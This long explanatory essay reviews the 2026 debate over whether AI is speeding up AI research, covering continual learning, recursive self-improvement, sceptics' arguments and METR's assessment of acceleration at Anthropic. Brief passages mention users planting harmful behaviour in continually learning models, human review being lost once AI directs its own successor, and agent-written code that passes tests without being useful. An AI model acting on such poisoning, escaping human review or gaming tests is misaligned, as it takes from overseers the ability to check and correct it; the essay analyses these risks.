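Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led Meta's AI research, thinks language models lack a model of the world and the ability to plan with it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts how the world would change after each possible action, then compares the predictions to choose what to do. He doubts that anyone can turn a language model, which predicts text, into such a system. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also wants an explicit model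 of the world, along with reasoning that manipulates symbols as algebra does. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposes hybrid systems in which a neural network could remain as one component. Both men still held these positions in 2026.

An assistant that remembered every correction would resolve most of Patel's complaint, but LeCun would still expect it to plan badly. If Karpathy is right, companies could add the missing ability to their current models within a few years, whereas Sutton's and LeCun's approaches would require them to start much of their work again.

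None of the five has shown by measurement where present methods will stop improving. Patel admits that researchers have repeatedly solved what he took to be the last obstacles, including general understanding and reasoning, without reaching AGI. This history complicates both sides' arguments, because language models have overcome limits that once looked fundamental, but each time people found that jobs required more than they had thought.

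### Whether language models can do without it

In August 2025, according to Transformer, Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". By February 2026 he was also saying that it might not be necessary. He argued that training on a wide range of tasks gives a model broad skills, and that the context window lets it pick up the details of a particular job. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that together these "may just be enough" for AI as capable as a data centre full of geniuses, though he wasn't certain.

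Amodei also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within one or two years, partly by making contexts longer. When Patel asked how long it would take for an AI video editor to match a person with six months on the job, Amodei gave roughly even odds that it would take one to three years.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further and expects that larger systems will, without a special method, produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Patel replies that even a model that became brilliant during a session would lose its new abilities when the session ended. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the model. That is a strong reason to want continual learning, but it doesn't show that AI would be of limited use without it.

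Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, emphasised other limits on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. Douglas said agents struggled when they lacked context or a good feedback loop, while Bricken still thought the problem was reliability. According to Patel, Bricken argued that even if AI progress stalled, companies could easily collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

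The macrophage example is the best reply to Bricken, since many tasks are too local to justify their own dataset. But its strength depends on what a training pipeline costs. If an AI agent could build one for a few dollars, doing so might be worthwhile even for a single laboratory's slides.

Douglas also predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month left in the year, that prediction looks wrong. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) describes systems that still rely on stored notes and often bring up irrelevant ones. In late November, Patel said that GPT-6 still couldn't do the job of his video editor.

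### Whether automated researchers could find the missing method

Even if continual learning needs a breakthrough, AI might be what makes it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes a scenario optimists imagine, in which AI becomes good enough at coding to automate AI research, and the automated researchers then invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. In this scenario, recursive self-improvement begins without the missing ability and later produces it.

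In December 2025, Patel found this "super implausible" because people have worked on the problem for most of a century and the automated researchers would lack a child's basic learning abilities. A year later he had largely changed his mind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his prediction that AI will by then at least match the best human experts in every field.

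He still doesn't think today's models learn well, and he still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything. But he now expects AI to become good at AI research without learning as people do, because a program can check many of the results, as in mathematics. In the essay that Noahpinion quotes, he notes that models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving, by his account, a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He thinks that once AI can do the research, it could make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

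One measure Patel suggests is how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Learning speed is what he thinks models lack, and if researchers can score it, automated agents can try thousands of methods and keep the ones that raise the score.

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objects that most of the difficulty is in defining a measure that systems can't game. For example, a model might master new games faster because it had practised on thousands of similar ones, yet learn a firm's filing habits no faster than before. Patel answers that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was built for translation but also worked for images.

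But the transformer is an example chosen with hindsight, because it succeeded. Some kinds of learning are also slow to test. Even an automated researcher needs six months, or a realistic simulation of an office, to find out whether an assistant improves over six months of office work.

### Why growth could be rapid once the problem is solved

Patel expects continual learning to make AI much more valuable even if AI never automates its own research. Copies of one model could work in many jobs at once and pool what they learned, while a person learns one job at a time and passes on little of that experience.

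Suppose invoices can go wrong in 1,000 equally common ways, and one copy of the assistant encounters ten of these problems each month and learns to handle them. Working alone, it would need more than eight years to encounter them all, even if no problem came up twice. If N copies work at different firms and pool what they learn, the chance that one copy misses a given problem in a month is 0.99, and the chance that all N miss it is 0.99^N. After a month, the pooled model can therefore handle a share of 1 − 0.99^N of the problems.

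| Copies at work | Problems the pooled model can handle after one month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | About 96 |
| 100 | About 634 |
| 1,000 | Practically all 1,000 |

With 100 copies, each can handle 634 problems after encountering only ten itself, without any improvement to the learning algorithm. If other copies were doing legal work and video editing, the same model would learn those jobs too. Patel thinks such a system could quickly become a superintelligence in practice. That would take more than pooling what the copies learn, because combining existing human skills from many jobs gives a system unusual breadth, but not necessarily more skill than the best person in each job.

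The table also shows where growth would slow, since another thousand copies would add almost nothing. Some real problems are rarer than others, so new ones would keep appearing for longer than in the table. Patel doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see much that the other 999,999 had missed. He also expects continual learning to arrive gradually, taking another five to ten years after the early versions to reach the human level.

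In that essay, he did not expect the first company with continual learning to get far ahead of its competitors, because they would soon copy the method. By August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he thought the leader's advantage would grow, since the best model would attract the most users and learn the most from them. The two predictions are only partly compatible. Rivals might copy a learning method within months, but they would still lack what the leader's model had learned from its users.

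Pooling works only if customers allow it. The assistant learns from real invoices, which contain names and prices that a firm would not want a competitor's assistant to reveal. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who share their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. If a random half of the 1,000 firms refused, the other 500 would still encounter more than 99% of the problems within a month. But banks and hospitals would be more likely to refuse than most firms, and the pooled model would miss the problems that only they encounter.

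The lessons that different copies learn can also conflict. If one firm files by client and another by date, each copy learns the right rule for its own firm, but averaging the changes to their weights could produce a model that follows neither rule reliably. Patel acknowledges that merging many separately updated versions may be harder than updating one. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested to him that specialised agents could instead send their experience back to a central model, which would train on it in batches. That model would still have to distinguish general lessons from those specific to one firm.

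Mistakes spread along with the lessons. If one lesson in 20 is wrong, a copy working alone learns one mistake every two months. The pooled model learns about 50 in its first month and passes them to every firm. Users could also plant harmful behaviour on purpose, and Patel knows of little research on keeping a model safe while its weights keep changing. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning, Transformer reports.

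A company could avoid some of these problems by giving each customer a separate set of weights, but this could be expensive. Chips run a large model efficiently only when many requests use the same weights at once. Patel estimates that one DeepSeek model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and that a person with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computation per request. Small add-ons to shared weights would cost much less, if they can hold what the assistant has learned. If they can't, large companies will be able to afford assistants that learn their habits in the weights long before small firms can.

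## The view that AI speeds up research without a runaway

Some people accept that AI already helps to build better AI but doubt that the process will run away. They expect the remaining problems to get harder with each advance, and they point out that research also needs chips, money and good judgement. AI would then raise the pace of progress but not keep raising it. Most of the arguments for this view predate METR's November report that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so readers can check whether the people who made them expected such a speedup.

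### Ball's two kinds of recursion

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, distinguished weak from strong recursion in his personal newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the week after METR's report. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Ball considers this the normal pattern in the history of technology. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as he knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do this, because each generation teaches the next but doesn't design its children's brains.

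Ball accepts METR's finding as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. He notes that METR measured progress on "well-specified tasks" and suspects that people did most of the specifying. He seems to confuse the tasks Anthropic uses to test its models, which METR's phrase describes, with the research tasks involved in building them. Knowing who wrote a test doesn't tell us who directed the research behind the model. Better support for Ball's conclusion comes from Anthropic's staff, who told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers.

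The comparison with iron is also limited because AI is starting to take over some of researchers' decisions, which better iron never did for smiths. We therefore can't infer from the historical pattern how far AI will advance.

A company could move from one to the other without a clear break, although Ball presents them as different in kind. Suppose developing a new model takes 100 days of people's work followed by 20 days of experiments, and AI can do any part of the people's work almost instantly.

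| Days of work left to people | Total days | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 1 |
| 50 | 70 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 4 |
| 1 | 21 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 20 | 6 |

The last row is strong recursion, yet it is barely faster than the row above it. Removing the last day of human work would increase speed much more if experiments were nearly instant too. The difference in pace is therefore mostly one of degree, but the difference in control is closer to one of kind, because that day may be the last chance for somebody to notice a problem and stop.

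Ball cares most that people stay in charge "in actual fact", and he opposes rules against using AI to improve AI. He thinks even weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has. He published the distinction after METR's report, so it explains the doubling only in hindsight.

### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), treats autonomy and runaway growth as separate questions. He describes five types of self-improvement, the first of which is AI that makes researchers more productive. In types 2 to 4, AI works with increasing autonomy, but each improvement is still harder to find than the last. Returns grow only in type 5. Naam sees real progress on types 1 and 2 and expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but he doubts that it would lead to type 5 without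 a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, so an initial 1% gain in capability would grow to only about 1.1% to 1.25% in total. He calls the calibration tentative.

Part of Naam's case is that companies get little extra research from much more AI activity. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), he points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. He describes diminishing returns with a power law, in which output grows as the input raised to some exponent. Doubling the output takes 4 times the input if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. OpenAI's two figures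 correspond to an exponent of about 0.1.

That calculation probably understates the returns. Experiments need chips as well as agents, so a shortage of compute for experiments could have limited how many were run. Researchers may also have used the extra tokens to choose better experiments instead of running more.

Naam applies the same reasoning to large groups of agents, which he thinks help much more with speed than with solving harder problems. OpenAI's announcement that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem that Patel cites, in 88 hours seems to contradict this. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* is more optimistic. It reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, with tools for sending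 messages, and suggests that groups may turn extra computation into better results, at least up to a point. If training improves cooperation, experiments with earlier agents would understate what later ones can do.

Naam did not predict the doubling. According to Noahpinion, which published both essays, one of Naam's arguments in September was that there was no sign yet of faster progress. By METR's estimate, Anthropic had already been speeding up for almost a year. Naam could hardly have known this, because much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

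In November, Naam accepted in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic had accelerated. He attributed much of this to the company catching up with its rivals, and cited work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain. He also called it irresponsible of Anthropic to make METR remove its most compelling evidence.

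The point about spending is more important. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Ball notes that companies have also greatly increased the computation they use to run models, which do much of the coding, data generation and analysis. If this increase doubled the pace, the future pace will depend on how fast companies can add chips. A feedback loop that needs ever larger budgets can still speed up research a lot, but it can't run away without that spending.

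### Lambert's losses at each step

Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument from his experience training models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, written for Interconnects earlier in 2026, he expects AI to become central to its own development, but with some of the benefit lost at every step.

Some of the speedup is lost because AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. An agent can lower a model's error on a fixed test by trying thousands of changes, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, and a change that helps with one task can damage others. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. During his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, many people expected automated searches for better model designs to transform the field, but the searches never changed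 his job. That precedent applies less well to current agents, because they write new code, while the earlier systems searched among options that people had defined. Lambert expects language models to do more than those systems did.

Lambert also expects large groups of agents to waste much of their effort. One researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can supervise 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. An AI manager could supervise them instead, but he thinks it would run into the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions, so the thousandth agent often repeats what another has tried. Salvaggio makes the same objection and argues that a self-improving system would need a source of variety.

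The remaining loss is organisational. People decide which projects get the chips, and Lambert doubts that a company would let AI models use billions of dollars' worth of computation without supervision. He says this doesn't slow research much, though it does make a sudden loss of control less likely.

Lambert came closer than Naam to predicting what happened. He expected a year or more of rapid progress and wrote that 2026 would "feel like a huge step". But he gave no figure for the speed-up, and he thought the trend would look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

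Whether he is right may depend on the measure of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, if models gained 15 points a year, their progress on the index would be linear, but the length of the tasks they could complete would grow eightfold each year.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own limits. A hospital, for instance, can't adopt a new system until it has established that the system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

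They also doubt that progress grows in proportion to the amount of research. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to cluster around popular ideas, as they did when most of the field neglected neural networks for decades. AI agents trained on the same literature could make this clustering worse.

The essay contains no forecast of how fast one company's benchmark scores would rise, so METR's result neither confirms nor refutes it. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that benchmarks are a poor guide to practical usefulness, and scores could rise twice as fast without changing how fast hospitals adopt AI. This makes their view robust, but also hard to test with evidence from inside the laboratories. Their argument is more about AI's effects on the economy than about whether a runaway can happen in research, which the companies can pursue without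 waiting for hospitals to adopt AI.

### The slower forecasts and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date.

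Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Someone with that estimate who names 2050 as the halfway date therefore gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected earlier dates. In a copy of its question list from 26 July 2026, the community's estimate was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The definitions differ from the institute's. The weaker milestone mostly requires a single system to pass a set of tests, and the stronger one also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. None of these forecasts reflects METR's November assessment.

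Earlier expert forecasts of benchmark progress were much too slow. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. In 2026 the institute noted that its median expert again seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

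These errors are a good reason to move the slower forecasts to earlier dates, though it is unclear how much earlier. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on a mathematics test may still be right about how long AI will take to match the best tenth of professionals in every office job.

The people closest to the subject didn't foresee the doubling either. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after the report. The surprise therefore counts against other people's forecasts as well as the sceptics'.

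### Whether gradual progress would be slow

People who expect AI to drive its own development soon can accept much of this and still say that it offers little comfort. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate, three years would bring as much progress as six did before, and six years ago the most capable language model was GPT-3. Even without a runaway, companies and governments would have half the usual time to deal with each new ability.

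Naam's own figures raise a similar problem. He finds that benchmarks overstate the length of research task that AI can reliably complete inside companies by a factor of 33 or more. But even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, and benchmark horizons double that many times in two and a half years at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year and five points per doubling. Naam answers that horizons on real tasks have been growing much more slowly than those on benchmarks, so the gap is widening. If he is right, the delay could be long, though it would be short if horizons on real tasks started to keep pace with those on benchmarks.

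The philosopher Toby Ord describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a particular date. Someone could therefore be right that a true singularity won't happen and still be unprepared for growth this fast.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

A single doubling of the pace doesn't refute the view. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an earlier essay from Am I Stronger Yet? on the same side, allowed for periods of acceleration that later fade. But if METR's next measurements showed Anthropic moving at three times its old pace and then five, while spending on chips and experiments grew no faster than before, diminishing returns could not be as severe as Naam estimates.

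The kind of discovery AI makes is a better test of Lambert's view. He expects agents to be excellent at improving existing methods but doubts that they will produce a new approach, such as continual learning. He would have good reason to reconsider if agents chose to work on that problem and, without a person supplying the central idea, found a method that worked in a leading model. Ball would have to conclude that strong recursion had begun if such agents went on to plan and build the next model themselves, even if it was only slightly better than the last.

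## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The fullest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, figures for training compute and staffing, measurements of how efficient its training methods had become, and surveys in which employees estimated how much AI helped them.

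In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The main result therefore depends on scores that Anthropic supplied.

Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes some disagreement within the team. METR had reasons to doubt that it would find a large acceleration. Progress has diminishing returns and depends heavily on computing power, so a marked change of pace would probably require some other input to grow very quickly.

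### From test scores to a rate of progress

METR's main published calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In outline, METR plots each model's score against its date and compares the slope before October 2025 with the slope after. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 19 divided by 10, or 1.9.

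METR's actual estimate is also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for noise in the scores, but not for the choice of which models to include or how to combine the benchmarks. Lorica reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. An estimate of 1.1 would mean the pace had barely changed, while 2.9 would mean it had nearly tripled. This range is a good reason to prefer METR's looser overall judgement to the more precise-looking 1.9.

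The result also depends on whether the earlier pace was typical. In the example above, if Anthropic's normal pace had been 13 points a year rather than ten, then 19 points would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times. METR lists an unusually slow start as one reason its estimate may be too high.

When METR includes models from other developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up, since a company that is behind can gain quickly by adopting what others have already tried, or that Anthropic had a real speed-up that its rivals had not matched. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how much faster the whole field is moving, but it doesn't measure how much AI has helped Anthropic.

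Another weakness is that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers. Models train heavily on such tasks, so their scores could accelerate while their ability to do less clearly defined work did not. METR also says its estimate may be too low, because some of the growth rates it saw appear to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

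### From a faster rate to its cause

Progress has accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Another improvement in training could have had a similar effect at Anthropic in late 2025.

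In spring 2026, just after Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, Todd considered possible explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The high score might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the index. The training run might have been unusually large, since the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and was perhaps five times the size. The model might have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that raise scores on many long tasks at once. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought a fluke or a large training run most likely.

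METR found that the estimate stayed high with later models, which makes a fluke less likely. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute was already growing during the earlier, slower period, so only faster growth could explain the speedup.

Todd's point about general skills is harder to rule out, because a model that had learned to plan better would produce the same steep rise in scores as a company that had become better at research. METR couldn't tell these apart from the scores alone, so it also used interviews, surveys and internal evidence that Anthropic later removed from the public report. It found the interviews and surveys hard to interpret but consistent with AI use doubling the pace of progress.

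METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR considers the 80% very uncertain. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done over the same year without Claude, and the causes are hard to separate. For example, an agent that writes experiments quickly is more useful to a company with enough chips to run them.

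### The objections and Anthropic's reply

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. thezvi takes the redactions to mean that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

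The sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. According to Hyperdimensional, the sceptics objected to a lack of empirical rigour, due largely to the redactions, and argued that Anthropic's progress might come from spending on computing power that is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

The point about rigour is a fair criticism of the public report. The point about spending is compatible with METR's result, because METR did not rule out that the extra computing power went to running the models that help with research. If it did, AI sped up the work, but at a growing cost.

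Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument has some force, but any company could use it to keep an unwelcome finding private. He also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its rate of progress in the coming weeks.

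METR is reasonably independent by the standards of the field. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although the companies it works with give it free access to their models.

### Why public and internal models gave different pictures

On their own, the models Anthropic had released were still consistent with a single jump, at Mythos, followed by progress at the usual rate. A jump and a lasting change of pace are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a developer's models normally gain ten points a year. If a new method adds five points at once and progress then continues as before, the models will have gained ten points after six months. If the pace doubles instead, they will also have gained ten. After a full year, the gains will be 15 points with the jump and 20 with the doubled pace.

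METR could track progress further because it had scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), these scores are why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

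Estimates of AI progress also depend on which models are compared. In spring, Mythos Preview appeared to be on trend on Epoch AI's public index, but on Anthropic's index it seemed to show six months of progress in two months. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks. But a reader of his essay said the public estimate had only been converted from Anthropic's own scores, because Epoch AI had not yet published one. If so, the same data looked ordinary compared with every company's models but impressive compared with Anthropic's earlier ones. METR's estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 differ in much the same way.

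### How Anthropic's own account changed

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR reviewed this part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

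METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, such as its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself. METR reported something close to this six months later.

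The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and said the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the private version contained figures that imply an acceleration of 1.97 by METR's calculation. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers no indication that the figure was so close to 2.

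METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, although the catastrophic risk from its models was low at the time. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

The published estimates since August vary considerably:

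| Source of the estimate in 2026 | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| The private version, as METR calculates it | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's benchmark estimate, 5 November | 1.9 times |

Anthropic's published estimates had reached at least 1.5 before METR's report appeared. METR added a higher figure, scores from newer models and a judgement from outside the company that AI was the main cause. The differences between the estimates don't form a trend, because they come from different models and different kinds of evidence.

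Anthropic then went further than METR, amending its stock-market filing on 10 November to say that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Eight days earlier, the filing had said only that the company might meet it soon. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current models. So the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic does not think that model meets the threshold, though the company is uncertain.

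Anthropic's policy allows it to decide based on what it expects. This makes sense for a warning system, because a new model's scores can show faster progress only after the research behind that model is finished. In an earlier amendment, the company admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

But Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. METR saw some of the forecasts but was not allowed to describe them. The decision is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it adds no measurement to METR's. The policy also requires that even greater acceleration seem likely if the trend continues, so Anthropic has in effect said that it expects the pace to keep rising.

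### How much faster researchers say they work

Anthropic's employees report productivity gains far larger than the change in the company's overall pace. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The median answer for Opus 4.6 in February was two, and the average for Mythos Preview was four. If these answers were accurate and comparable, the productivity gain from AI would have grown sixfold in about eight months.

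METR treats the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a gain for one person doesn't carry over in full to the whole company. Anthropic estimated in spring that even a true fourfold gain for its researchers would less than double its rate of progress. That estimate depends on how well extra labour can replace other inputs.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say they are 12 times as productive. A researcher might ask Claude to build an interactive chart of her results. It takes an hour instead of the 12 it would have taken by hand, so she reports a 12-fold gain. But without Claude she would have drawn a rough graph in 20 minutes and learned almost as much from it. The chart is better than the graph, but Claude hasn't saved her 11 hours.

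For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI in March, it asked separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. METR warns that even careful respondents struggle with complicated questions about quantities.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the models of spring 2026 had reached this level.

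Outside estimates from that period were much lower than the staff's. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the announcement of Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later at OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd reports the same estimate of 1.6 from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and calculates that it would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

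If METR is right about the autumn, either AI became much more useful in the following six months or these estimates were too low. Both are possible, since Anthropic's staff were using much better models by October. The benefit was probably growing quickly, as the surveys indicated, even if their numbers were too high.

### Why code counts overstate output

Counting code avoids the problem of asking people, but the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much more gets done. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges. Claude's share would be 90% if an engineer kept writing 100 lines a day and Claude added 900, which is ten times as much code as before. It would also be 90% if the engineer went from 100 lines a day to ten and Claude wrote the other 90, which is the same amount of code as before.

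The eightfold rise in the code each engineer merges per day is more informative, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still very informative. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and concludes from standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He presents the note as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

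A simple version of the reasoning treats research as a combination of coding and other work:

research output = coding^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of a researcher's time that coding took before AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of eight) when a is one half, 2 when it is one third, and about 1.5 when it is one fifth. The gain is always smaller than eightfold because more code doesn't replace the other work, such as deciding what to test and interpreting the results.

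The weakest assumption is that each line of code is as useful as before. When code took more effort to write, researchers wrote it mainly for ideas they already thought were promising. Now they can also test ideas that are less likely to work. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one reader describes this happening with product ideas, which people can now test more quickly and cheaply but which turn out to be good about as often as before. AI-written code can also be longer than necessary or duplicate existing code.

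Code can also pass tests without being useful. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its shorter research updates, reported in March that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents write for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. This is a reason to distrust estimates based on how many tasks an agent appears to complete. It is not a reason to halve Anthropic's eightfold figure, which covers only code that the company merged.

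### Experiments and discoveries

A controlled experiment should measure the speedup better than surveys or code counts. In METR's best-known trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took about 20% longer with AI and greatly overestimated how much the tools had helped. The trial is still a good reason to doubt self-reports, but its measurement of speed is too old to apply to the agents of late 2026.

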